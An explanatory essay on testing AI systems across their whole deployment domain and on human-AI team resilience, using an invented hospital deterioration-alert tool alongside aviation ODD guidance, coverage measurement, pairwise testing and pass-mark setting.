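# Testing AI Across Its Whole Domain of Use, and Testing How People and AI Cope Together When It Fails

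## What robustness and resilience mean, and whose they are

Tests of AI systems usually measure average accuracy, the share of test cases the system gets right. A high average can hide one kind of case that the system mostly gets wrong, and it doesn't show what users do when the system is wrong. Testing across the whole domain of use exposes these hidden failures because the tester lists the kinds of situation in which people will use the system and checks each one separately. Finding out what users do requires a joint test, in which people and the system work through the same cases together, including some that the system gets wrong.

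Suppose a hospital has a tool that monitors each ward patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood results, and warns the nurses when a patient is getting worse. (The tool and its numbers are invented.) In one year 1,000 patients deteriorate, and the tool gives a timely warning for 900 of them, or 90%. Sixty of the 1,000 take beta-blockers, which slow the heart, so a patient who is bleeding internally may never develop the fast pulse that triggers most of the tool's warnings. The tool gives a timely warning for 21 of these 60, or 35%. For the other 39, a nurse has to notice without the tool's help that the patient looks grey and confused.

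### Model, technical system, joint system

The model is the trained component that turns the measurements into a risk score. A tester can examine it on its own by running old patient records through it and comparing the scores with what happened to the patients. The model is part of a larger technical system, which also includes the feeds from the monitors and the laboratory, the threshold that turns a score into an alarm, and the screen. If the laboratory feed runs six hours late, even a faultless model will base its scores on six-hour-old blood results, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, focus mainly on this larger "AI-enabled system" and point out that failures can arise from interactions between its components as well as from the model.

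The joint system is larger again, consisting of the people and the AI doing a task together, with their displays and procedures. Here that means the nurses, the doctor they call, the tool, and the rules on who does what after an alarm. The joint system can perform far worse than the model. A deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, describes the case. The researchers who studied it traced the trouble to social and physical circumstances in the clinics, which they found only by going there. In *Human-AI Teaming: Review of the NAS Report*, Quandt takes from the same report the general point that good performance by each member of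 a team does not guarantee good performance by the team. The combination can even do worse than the people would have done unaided.

So a supplier, a hospital IT department and a ward manager may each say "we tested it" and mean three different objects.

### Robust to what?

The deployment domain is every situation in which the hospital will use the tool, even rare ones. It includes patients on beta-blockers, understaffed nights, and the week when the hospital changes its blood-pressure cuffs.

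Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. It may well explain the beta-blocker failure if the developers trained the tool in a hospital with few heart patients. But the same failure could occur without any shift. Suppose 6% of the training patients took beta-blockers, exactly as on the wards. A model trained to be right as often as possible could still rely on pulse, since pulse works for the other 94%, and the hit rate for patients on beta-blockers would still be 35%. A tester who looked only for differences between the training data and the data in use would miss this failure.

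Robustness means keeping specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. A robustness claim must therefore specify the system, the behaviour it keeps, the conditions and the pass mark. In an example from Owotogbe and colleagues, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images carry a stated amount of random noise. Blur, fog and changes of lighting each need a separate test, because evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to the others.

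Two claims about the ward tool (with invented pass marks) show why this matters in practice:

- With one blood-pressure reading in ten missing, the tool still gives a timely warning in at least 85% of all deteriorations.
- For patients on beta-blockers, with every reading present, it gives a timely warning in at least 80% of deteriorations.

The tool could pass a test with missing readings, but it badly fails the claim about beta-blockers. If a brochure called it "robust" because of the missing-readings test, every number in the brochure could be correct and a nurse on a heart ward would still draw the wrong conclusion. Control engineering's definition of robustness requires specifying what a system is robust to. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience* (2018) describes robustness in that field as the sensitivity of a system's performance to a well-defined set of disturbances.

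*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) cites Carlson and Doyle's (2000) argument that systems made robust to the disturbances their designers expected become fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in the design. Woods adds that as systems grow in scale and interdependence, their average performance improves but the proportion of large collapses also grows. This claim is about complex systems in general, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rate of a tool on a hospital ward. But it does give a reason not to treat better average performance as evidence that rare failures are going away too.

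A tester can write a long, explicit list of conditions, which engineers call an operational design domain, but it can't include every condition. A robustness claim covers only the conditions on the list. For any others, we need to know how the ward copes.

### Four meanings of resilience

Resilience is the capacity to keep or regain acceptable performance when something disrupts the work, even something nobody planned for. Writers on the subject often use the word more narrowly. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, works in resilience engineering, which studies how organisations handle surprise. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorts the uses of the word into the four senses described below. The ward scenario, in which a network fault silences the warning tool for a night, is an illustration.

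| Sense | Meaning | What to look at on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Recovering from a disruption and returning to the earlier state | How soon the tool and the usual routine are back |
| Robustness | Absorbing a disruption without losing function | Whether warnings keep coming over a backup line |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching at the edge of one's capacity when surprise comes | Whether staff add observation rounds, drop paperwork and borrow a nurse from next door |
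| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the ability to adapt, over years, as conditions change | Whether the ward can still do all this after several new tools and a turnover of staff |

Imagine two hospitals on that night. At one, the tool is back in twenty minutes, but nobody checks the patients in the meantime. At the other, it stays down until morning, but the nurses find every patient who deteriorates. Managers who agree on all these facts will call the first hospital more resilient if they mean rebound, and the second if they mean graceful extensibility.

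Better vocabulary would not settle the whole disagreement, because the four concepts can conflict. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, by Eisenberg at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives an example from power grids. Composite poles make a grid more robust because they survive storms better than wooden ones. But they cost more, and they worsen rebound by making the line harder to restore afterwards.

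How people define resilience also affects what they do. Smaggus, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare*, note that a hospital or ward that understands resilience as rebound may focus on recovery after the event, while one that understands it as graceful extensibility is more likely to work on its weak points beforehand. They read the media releases that the governments of New South Wales and Ontario issued about COVID-19 between December 2019 and August 2020, and found that the word "resilience", where it appeared, was used in the reactive sense. The releases are decent evidence of how officials use the word, although they are a limited record of what the governments did.

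Scholars also disagree about whether there are four senses. *Resilience and active inference*, which rests on a broad literature review, identifies three: resisting change, returning to a good state, and enlarging the range of good states available. The third seems to cover both of Woods's more ambitious senses. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* gives a single definition, that a resilient system adjusts its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that it can go on performing as required. Almost any good outcome would satisfy this definition. A test report that a team "showed resilience" is therefore close to uninformative unless it includes what disrupted the work, what the testers measured and over what period.

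### Brittleness, and the people who make up for it

Brittleness is a sudden collapse of performance at or beyond the edge of what a system was built to handle. Graceful extensibility is its opposite, the ability to stretch at that edge and keep working. Woods's theory of the two starts from the observation that resources are finite and the world keeps changing, so every system has an edge and events will sooner or later push it past that edge. The edge moves and may be blurred, and the people responsible for the system tend to be overconfident about where it lies.

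In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods says that whether a system stretches or collapses depends on how much capacity to respond it has left. He calls running out of that capacity saturation. When two patients are deteriorating, four nurses have some slack, and one of them may well walk past a third bed and notice what the tool missed. When five patients are deteriorating, the nurses have no slack, and the same miss goes unnoticed. The collapse looks sudden, although they had been losing slack all evening. A joint test on a quiet afternoon can therefore give a misleadingly good result.

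Woods lists three ways in which the capacity to stretch breaks down. The first is decompensation, where problems arrive faster than the system can respond, as on the ward with five failing patients. The second is working at cross-purposes, where each group does its own job well but makes another's harder, as when the intensive care unit protects its last bed while the ward needs it. The third is getting stuck in outdated approaches, as when ward staff keep trusting the alarm settings of two years ago although the patients have changed.

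Woods also argues that adaptive capacity has to exist before the disruption that requires it, so a tester can look for it in advance, in staffing levels, practised skills and the authority to depart from routine. He further claims, most bluntly in the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than that brittleness would suggest because some people in some roles fill the gaps. If he is right, a year without a serious miss on the ward could mean that the tool is good, or that experienced nurses fill a poor tool's gaps every night, and a tester cannot tell which from the operating record alone. A hospital that cuts experienced staff because the record is good may therefore be losing the people who were preventing serious misses.

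The evidence for the theory comes mostly from case studies of emergency rooms, space missions, military units and the engineers who keep large websites running. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) described *Graceful extensibility in asset management* as a first attempt to assess the theory empirically. They compared its ten basic propositions with the history of the V250, a high-speed train that entered service between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012, years late. The operators withdrew it on 17 January 2013, after one train lost a base plate to ice. Of 430 coded items of evidence, 176 were relevant to the theory, and most of the predicted patterns matched. This support is encouraging but weak, because they chose the case as a known failure, and a match with one failure cannot show that the theory separates failures from successes. A tester can still use the theory's advice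 to watch how much capacity the team has left, without accepting all ten propositions.

Resilience also depends on the machine. A nurse who cannot tell that the laboratory feed is late, for example, has little chance of working around it. *EDGE*, a completed programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, set out to build tools for designing and testing interfaces that let operators understand a machine's state well enough to adapt its use in situations nobody anticipated. The agency judged that most existing interfaces did this poorly.

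### What the National Academies concluded in 2022

The 2022 National Academies report is still the most authoritative statement on resilient teams of people and AI. Its eleven-member committee worked for nine months from a review of published research, with military operations in mind, so its findings are expert judgement about that research. The committee wanted AI that is robust across a wide variety of missions and also works well with people, the two properties discussed so far.

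The National Academies found little research or guidance on how to analyse, design and evaluate such teams at the limits of the AI's abilities, and called for methods to test team performance "at or beyond the competence boundary" of the AI. On the ward, this means deliberately including the beta-blocker patients in the nurses' tests, along with some cases more unusual than any the tool's specification covers.

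The committee named three sources of uncertainty in any such team:

- People, both inside and outside the system, whose behaviour varies. One nurse rechecks a quiet patient and another does not.
- The environment, which for a hospital might mean an influenza wave or a closed ward next door.
- The AI's blind spots, which are the conditions under which it is not robust.

Designers introduced earlier aids such as radar to reduce uncertainty, but AI's blind spots add a new source of it. The committee's examples come from Tesla cars. One mistook the moon for a traffic light, which was fairly harmless. Others crashed into a tractor trailer or a barrier, killing their drivers, and the committee attributed these crashes to a blind spot combined with human inattention. Such combinations are the reason to vary the sources of uncertainty together. A test that holds the nurses' attention constant, or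 runs only on calm days, will miss accidents that happen only when two things go wrong at once.

According to the report, researchers often measured team resilience by the time a person needs to regain control after leaving the work to the automation. Some were developing fuller measures; one group disturbed a simulated team and tracked how its people and machines behaved before, during and after. The committee judged these efforts to be at an early stage and asked for more research to produce practical measures. Auditing robustness is also at an early stage, though it seems easier. Owotogbe and colleagues found no earlier catalogue of what such an audit should cover, and nobody has yet evaluated their 44 requirements in real audits.

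### The order of the work

A hospital cannot wait for the research to settle, and enough is already known to put the work in a sensible order. Describing the domain comes first, because nobody will select beta-blocker cases for a test until someone has listed beta-blockers as a condition. Testing the model comes next. It is cheap and needs no nurses, and the failures it finds supply the misleading cases for the joint test, which needs nurses and so can include far fewer cases. The joint test should measure how much performance the team loses when the tool is wrong, how much it regains, and how long that takes on a busy night. The hospital then has to act on the results by changing the tool or the screen, adding staff, or keeping the tool away from patients for whom it does not work.

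## Describing the domain and choosing cases that cover it

To describe a deployment domain, a tester lists what varies from one use of the system to the next, which values each of these things can take, which values cannot occur together, how often each value occurs, and how much harm a failure would do under those conditions. The tester then chooses test cases from that description. The tester starts by watching people do the job in which the system will be used, because a list written in an office includes only the conditions that people there already know about.

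### Watching the work

The diabetic-retinopathy system that had problems in Thai clinics shows what a laboratory test can leave out. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million patients with diabetes, so software that grades photographs of the retina could save a lot of specialist time. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm of this kind with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. The sample was large and came from real patients, but it did not include photographs too poor to grade.

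Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics. They found that clinics with few resources struggled to deliver the image quality the model required. Image quality was a condition of the domain, and some images in the clinics were worse than any in a set of gradable images.

In a hypothetical clinic, 20 of 100 patients have photographs that fall below the model's quality threshold. The model grades 95% of the other 80 correctly, which is 76 patients. The supplier reports 95% accuracy because it leaves out the 20 rejected photographs, but only 76% of the clinic's patients get a correct grade.

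The National Academies called the system unusable in those clinics, but that doesn't mean this kind of screening is unusable in general. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study that ran in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020, found 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 patients, with retina specialists reviewing every image as a safeguard. An ungradable image was one of the reasons for referring a patient, so the results took poor photographs into account. The evidence from the field visits is also narrower than its fame suggests, since the clinics were in two provinces, Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Eleven clinics are enough to show that a condition occurs in practice, but measuring how common it is requires counting.

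To observe the ward, the tester should spend a few shifts there, at least one of them at night, and note every time the tool's inputs differ from what its designers assumed. (The ward tool is still an invented example.) A nurse might measure blood pressure at two o'clock, write it on a paper towel and type it in at three, so the tool receives an hour-old reading with a new time stamp. While a patient spends ninety minutes in the scanner, the tool receives no data. The tester should also ask the nurses which patients they would never judge by their pulse. An experienced nurse will probably mention patients on beta-blockers, which slow the pulse.

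### Turning notes into a table

The next job is to turn the notes into parameters, which are the things that vary, and to cut each into a handful of values. Here is an invented table for the ward tool:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Drug or device affecting the pulse | none; beta-blocker; other slowing drug; pacemaker; drug that quickens the pulse |
| Age | 18–39; 40–59; 60–74; 75–84; 85 and over |
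| Ward | medical; surgical; heart; maternity; elderly care |
| Cause of deterioration | bleeding; infection; breathing failure; heart failure; stroke |
| Time since the last full observations | under 1 hour; 1–2; 2–4; 4–8; over 8 |
| Age of the latest blood results | under 2 hours; 2–6; 6–12; 12–24; over 24 |
| Missing readings | none; pulse; blood pressure; breathing rate; two or more |
| Delay in typing readings in | none; up to 15 minutes; 15–60 minutes; 1–2 hours; over 2 hours |

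For the joint test, the tester will add parameters that affect the nurses more than the model, such as the number of patients each nurse has.

The boundaries between ranges should fall where the tool or the staff might start to behave differently, so the ranges will rarely be equally wide. If the ward routinely takes a full set of observations every four hours, four hours is a sensible boundary, because a longer gap means somebody skipped a round. The top value should exceed what the procedure allows.

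Eight parameters with five values each make 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, but some of these can't happen. No patient on the maternity ward is over 60, which rules out three age bands there. Each band accounts for 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations on that ward, so excluding all three removes 46,875, or 12%, and leaves 343,750. Combinations that are possible but against the rules have to stay in. Ward policy may forbid entering a reading two hours late, but on a bad night it happens anyway. I would treat every deletion as a safety decision and record the reason for it, because deleted combinations will never be tested.

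The frequency of each value comes from the hospital's records. In the invented year, 60 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorated took beta-blockers, so the frequency of that value is 6%. Clinicians judge how much harm a miss would do, ranking an internal bleed that kills within the hour above an infection that leaves half a day to act. Frequency and harm should stay in separate columns, because multiplying them can give a rare lethal condition the same score as a common trivial one, even though the two need different tests.

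### The operational design domain in aviation

Among the fields that supplied this vocabulary, aviation has the most developed official guidance. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which distinguishes the operational domain from the operational design domain (ODD). The operational domain states the conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work. The ODD covers only what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, meaning the model and the hardware and software immediately around it that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The ODD refines the operational domain because choosing training data requires a more detailed description than pilots need.

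The operational domain of the ward tool might be "adult inpatients on any ward, at any hour". Its ODD would specify a pulse from 20 to 220, blood results up to 24 hours old, and at most one reading in ten missing. A bleeding patient on beta-blockers with a pulse of 80 falls within all these limits, so an ODD that lists only the model's inputs would include her without mentioning her condition. The ODD therefore also needs the relevant facts about patients that are not included in those inputs.

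EASA wants developers to use the ODD to select and prepare data, and to monitor the model's inputs in operation. In its concept paper, it expects test data to achieve "coverage of the whole ODD", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. These two requirements can conflict, because a complete test set includes rare combinations of conditions, while a representative set of a few hundred cases may contain none if it includes them only about as often as they occur.

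None of this is settled regulation yet, so a supplier who claims in late 2026 to meet EASA's new AI rules is claiming to meet a proposal. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, dates its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness to 10 November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet answered them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of the concept paper for comment by 12 August, widening it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. As of August 2025, the industry committee developing SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a standard for aeronautical machine learning, aimed to publish it in June 2026.

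### Measuring coverage step by step

The guidance leaves open how an applicant should demonstrate completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure with five steps:

1. Group parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and the intensity of rain, and check that the grouping hides no dangerous difference.
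2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and separate dependencies that follow from physical laws from those that appear only as patterns in data.
3. Use the dependencies to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter for safety.
4. Cut each parameter into ranges, called bins, with finer cuts where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test case, list the empty ones, create cases for them and count again.

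Coverage is the fraction of required combinations that the tests reach, and the procedure ends only when it equals 1. A tester can learn from a statistical pattern that a combination is unlikely, but the combination still counts as required, so removing it takes the certification authority's consent. A physical law, however, can show that a combination can't lead to an accident.

Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe each moment of an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these variables into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, respectively, gives 55,296,000 combinations.

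They reduced two of the variables to a single bin each. The other aircraft flew level in all their scenarios, so its vertical speed never varied. They set the previous advice aside because it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. That left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

The researchers removed encounters in which the aircraft were too far apart in altitude for a near collision in the time left. An aircraft that can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet a minute covers at most about 53 feet a second. A near collision means coming within 100 feet, so with 10 seconds left, it is possible only for aircraft within 100 + 533 = 633 feet of each other. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit is at least 1,500 feet, the edge of the domain, so the tester has to keep every altitude. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. These two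 rules cut the 192,000 combinations to 76,416, a reduction of 60%.

Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations. Of the 76,416 combinations that mattered, it covered 2,001, or 2.6%. More than two-thirds of the combinations it covered were ones the rules had excluded. Nobody had designed these scenarios for coverage, so the low figure is understandable, but it is a good reason not to treat the size of a test set as evidence of its breadth. The list of the 74,415 empty combinations is useful because testers can turn each one into a new scenario.

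The claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination is harder to accept. Collapsing the two variables removed 99.7% of the original 55,296,000 combinations before any physical rule applied. The result holds only for intruders in level flight, and it leaves untested whether the system behaves differently in the same geometry just after telling the pilot to climb. The two physical rules also rest on different assumptions. The altitude limit allows for an aircraft changing to its fastest climb or descent, while the other rule excludes aircraft because they are currently moving apart. But a bad instruction to a pilot who is safely climbing away could create a conflict.

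The demonstration also skipped the grouping step and used equal bins throughout instead of finer ones where the danger is greater. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge both and call the study a proof of concept. A hospital would face a further obstacle because the procedure handles only parameters that form a scale, such as age. A parameter with unordered values, such as "beta-blocker, pacemaker, none", has to be handled separately.

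Even so, counting combinations is better than several of the alternatives they review. One older measure treats everything inside the smallest shape that encloses all the test points as covered. If engineers tested the ward tool on only the youngest and oldest patients, that shape would include everyone in between. Another measure adds up the volumes of balls drawn around each test point, so the result depends on the size of the balls and can exceed 100%. In the closest precedent, by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, engineers divided the domain into subspaces but judged by eye whether each held enough examples.

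Full coverage by any of these measures means only that each region contains at least one test case. A combination counts as covered even if the model gets its only case wrong.

### Covering pairs when combinations are too many

A simulator can run through 76,416 encounters, but a hospital with 1,000 patient deteriorations a year would need 344 years to observe 343,750 combinations, even if no two patients fell into the same one. Software testers commonly deal with this problem by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination.

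Five drug values and five age bands make 25 pairs. Each test case contains exactly one of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 cases. The same cases also contain pairs of values from other parameters, such as ward and cause, or cause and missing reading. The eight parameters can be paired in 28 ways, each with 25 pairs of values, which makes 700 pairs of values in total. Each case covers 28 of them, so 25 cases would be just enough if no pair were repeated.

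With eight parameters, some pair always repeats in a set of 25 cases. If 25 cases did contain every pair exactly once, each case would share its drug with four others, its age band with four others, and so on through all eight parameters. These would all have to be different cases, because two cases that agreed on both drug and age band would repeat a pair. That requires 8 × 4 = 32 other cases, and only 24 exist. The ward tool therefore needs more than 25 cases, though a few dozen will do. Impossible combinations also need care, because a tester who has to discard a generated case that puts an 80-year-old on the maternity ward loses all 28 of its pairs.

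Testing pairs of conditions cuts the number of cases from 390,625 to a few dozen, but it can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose a patient on beta-blockers is bleeding. Her pulse stays flat, but her blood pressure falls and the tool warns. Another bleeding patient has no blood-pressure reading, but his pulse climbs and the tool warns. A third patient takes beta-blockers and has no blood-pressure reading, but he has an infection, and his rapid breathing triggers the warning. The tool has now passed a test of each pair. It could still miss the bleeding in a patient who takes beta-blockers and has no blood-pressure reading, because almost nothing in its data would indicate it.

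Eight parameters with five values each can be grouped into 56 triples, and each triple has 125 combinations of values, for 7,000 in total. A set of 35 cases can contain at most 35 × 56 = 1,960 of these three-way combinations, so at least 72% never appear. Covering all 7,000 takes at least 125 cases. A sensible compromise is to cover all two-way combinations, and to cover three-way combinations only among the few parameters that could plausibly hide the same warning sign.

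Pairwise sets have another weakness when the system under test is right only some of the time. The tool catches 35% of deteriorations in patients on beta-blockers, so a single case that pairs beta-blockers with the surgical ward has a 35% chance of passing. In a set of 35 cases, beta-blockers will appear about seven times, and the tester will probably see four or five misses. That is enough to raise suspicion, but seven cases are far too few to estimate the failure rate. The number of cases needed for an estimate depends on the pass mark.

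### Choosing cases, and where to get them

The most familiar way to choose cases is to draw them at random from the hospital's records, so that common situations appear often and rare ones seldom. Software engineers call this sampling from an operational profile. Only such a sample gives an unbiased average without reweighting. But a condition that accounts for one deterioration in 200 will be missing from a random sample of 200 cases 37% of the time. Stefani and colleagues contrast this approach with their own rule, which gives every combination equal weight and so puts effort into situations that hardly ever arise.

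Choosing cases by severity means testing more of the situations where a failure would do the most harm. This suits cases of internal bleeding, where a late warning can be fatal. But people rate only the dangers they can imagine, and nobody had foreseen the danger in a harmless-looking column of drug names.

A tester can also search for failures. The tester starts with a patient whom the tool only just caught, makes the pulse slightly slower or the blood result slightly older, runs the tool again, and keeps whichever change brings it closer to a miss. A computer can repeat this thousands of times overnight. Search finds weaknesses that testers would not find from records or judgement, but the number of failures it finds depends on how long it runs, so it cannot give a failure rate. It also tends to produce patients who could not exist, which the tester has to exclude using the list of impossible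 combinations.

A mixture works best, provided the tester keeps the parts separate. Suppose the tool catches 21 of the 60 patients on beta-blockers in the test set and 131 of the 140 others. The raw score is 152 out of 200, or 76%, which is too low because the tester deliberately included so many hard cases. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives 0.06 × 35% + 0.94 × 94%, or about 90%. Cases found by a search have no such share, so they belong in neither figure.

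The cases can come from the field, from simulation, or from real records that the tester has deliberately damaged. Field records capture oddities of real patients that nobody would think to invent. But they cover only what happened and what somebody wrote down. A cleaned-up archive also has the same problem as the gradable photographs, so the tester should ask what the people who assembled it discarded.

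Simulation can in principle produce any combination, and it suits VerticalCAS because the motion of aircraft follows known equations. An 80-year-old's response to bleeding is much harder to model. If a simulator leaves out the effect of beta-blockers on the pulse, it could produce 10,000 bleeding patients who all have a fast pulse. The tool would do well on all of them, but it would not have been tested on patients whose pulse stays slow because of the drug.

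Deliberately damaging existing patient records is an easy way to make test cases, and the tester still has the correct answer because what happened to the patient is already known. Deleting one blood-pressure reading in ten, or delaying every laboratory result by six hours, reproduces a technical fault almost exactly. Altering records is less suitable for imitating a different kind of patient. Subtracting 20 beats a minute from every pulse gives something like a patient on beta-blockers, but real patients on beta-blockers also tend to be older and have diseased hearts, and the tool may respond to those differences too. I expect a similar problem with retinal photographs, since darkening a good image may not reproduce the flaws in images from a clinic's camera.

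### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to measuring coverage is that it counts only the parameters on the list. If the ward table had no drug row, a tester could reach 100% coverage of the remaining rows and still miss the tool's worst failure.

This objection is more serious than it looks, because listing more parameters lowers the coverage score. Adding a ninth parameter with five values splits every old combination into five, so a test set with one case for each old combination now covers only a fifth of the new ones. With the same test cases, a careful tester who lists the ninth parameter reports 20% coverage, while a careless one who omits it reports 100%. A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without the list behind it, and a buyer can't use such figures to compare two suppliers who wrote their own lists.

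Stefani and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Their measure covers the conditions that engineers describe, but a neural network divides its inputs differently. It may respond to two inputs from the same bin in very different ways, and full coverage of the bins would not reveal that.

Testers can find conditions missing from the list by drawing cases from a source that doesn't depend on it. A random sample from the records will contain unlisted conditions in proportion to how often they occur, and the tester can read through the failures. In the invented year, the tool missed 100 patients, and 39 of them took beta-blockers, although such patients made up only 6% of the total. Anyone who reads those 100 records alongside the drug charts will notice how many of the patients took beta-blockers. Testing at a second hospital also helps, because its patients and habits differ in ways that nobody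 chose.

These checks find common omissions but miss rare ones, and they can't find a cause that the records don't mention. So the objection is partly right. A coverage figure is useful as a record of where the testers looked, but it doesn't estimate how much they failed to list.

### Domains for general-purpose models and agents

This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the model accepts any text. If its vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible requests of 100 fragments. Most are gibberish, but no equation separates the gibberish from what a tired nurse might type, whereas the physics of flight separates dangerous altitudes from harmless ones. Most differences between requests, such as task or language, also can't be placed on a scale. For the model by itself, there is therefore no sensible total from which to calculate a coverage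 percentage.

However, a hospital never deploys the model by itself. If it uses one to summarise patients' notes at the change of shift, the tester can describe the domain of that use much as before, by the length of the notes, how many people wrote them, whether two entries contradict each other, and whether somebody has pasted in a paragraph about a different patient. The tester can get frequencies from the wards and severities from clinicians. One question that EASA's September 2026 paper suggests to aviation authorities is what the system should *not* be used for, and this deserves a long answer for a model that will attempt almost anything. A nurse using the summarising tool will sooner or later ask it for a dose, so the hospital has to block such requests or add them to the domain and test them.

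The method therefore needs two changes. The first is to test several cases per cell, drawn at random from real notes. Altitudes in the same 30-foot bin are physically close, but two sets of long, contradictory notes in the same table cell may have little else in common, so one case per cell is very weak evidence. The second change is to measure how much actual use the description misses. Reviewers can sort 500 logged requests into the listed kinds. If 40 fit nowhere (another invented number), then about 8% of actual use lies outside the description. Reviewers can make this estimate only after a trial has produced logs, and can learn little from it about rare requests, but it measures part of the gap that ordinary coverage figures leave out.

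With agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps, each action also changes the situation for the next one. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ paths, too many to list, and the agent's choices determine which of them occur. A tester can still list starting situations, actions that can't be undone, and faults that may happen midway, such as a failed login or a doctor editing a record while the agent is reading it.

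It is also easier to limit an agent's domain by restricting its outputs than its inputs. If the agent can read the drug chart but cannot change it, no oddly worded request can make it prescribe. This is true only if the permissions work, so they need testing too.

In aviation, EASA's 2026 paper suggests that a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a nurse checked each summary against the complete notes in this way, the domain of possible inputs would matter much less. But the nurse would have to read all the notes, not just skim them, and would then have little use for the summary.

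European aviation guidance on language models themselves is at an earlier stage. EASA's 2024 concept paper included large language models in its category of hybrid AI, but its objectives covered only machine learning and deep learning. The extensions EASA named in June 2026 were reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and AVweb lists language models among the research topics at the agency's conference that September. A hospital that wants an operational design domain for its summarising tool will have to write one based on the task and revise it as the logs come in.

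## Setting the pass mark and judging the model condition by condition

Once a tester has listed the conditions and chosen cases for each, somebody has to decide how well the model must do in each condition and how many cases are needed to measure that. Both decisions should come before the test. A hospital that picks a pass mark after learning that its tool catches 35% of deteriorations in patients on beta-blockers will be somewhat tempted to set it low.

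### A claim that can turn out false

Suppose the brochure for the ward tool promises that it "stays robust when data are incomplete". (The tool, the brochure and all the numbers about the ward are invented.) No test result could contradict this sentence. To make it testable, the tester has to fill in five parts:

| Part | In the brochure | In a testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the tool | Version 4.2 of the model, with this hospital's alarm threshold |
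| Behaviour | stays robust | An alarm at least one hour before the patient needs intensive care or dies |
| Conditions | data are incomplete | Adults on medical and surgical wards, with one blood-pressure reading in ten missing at random |
| Measure | none | Share of deteriorations with such an alarm; false alarms per nurse per shift |
| Pass mark | none | At least 85%, shown with 95% confidence; at most three false alarms |

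The words "at random" matter because a tester can delete readings at random, but nurses skip them for a reason, perhaps because the patient is asleep or three others need help. A tool that handles random gaps may not handle the gaps nurses leave, so the claim should list those as excluded until somebody tests them. One practitioner surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues asked for explicit "out-of-scope" boundaries like this. The limit on false alarms matters too, because a tool that sounded an alarm for every patient would catch every deterioration.

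A pass mark can be a floor, such as 85%, or a limit on how far performance may fall from its normal level. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the second idea, that a robust system performs about as well under a disturbance as without it. But a bad tool can pass if the only test is a limit on the drop. If the ward tool catches 35% of deteriorations in patients on beta-blockers when every reading is present and 33% when some are missing, it loses only two points and would pass a five-point limit. The hospital should therefore use the floor to decide whether to use the tool. The drop is still worth recording, because a tool that falls from 99% to 86% under a mild disturbance may fall much further under a slightly worse one.

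Tamponi and colleagues say only that the tolerance should be lower where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions. A hospital can set a more specific floor by counting patients. Sixty patients on beta-blockers deteriorate each year. If the model catches at least 80% of them, it leaves at most 12 for the nurses to find alone, whereas at its present 35% it leaves 39. Clinicians can judge whether 12 missed patients is tolerable more easily than they can judge a percentage. Only a joint test can measure how many of those 12 the nurses would find.

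### What a test of the model leaves open

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish robustness testing, which produces observations, from auditing, which means judging whether those observations support the claim. Their review covered 74 studies selected from 2,890 records, and one of its main conclusions is that evidence about a model is not enough to establish whether the deployed system is robust.

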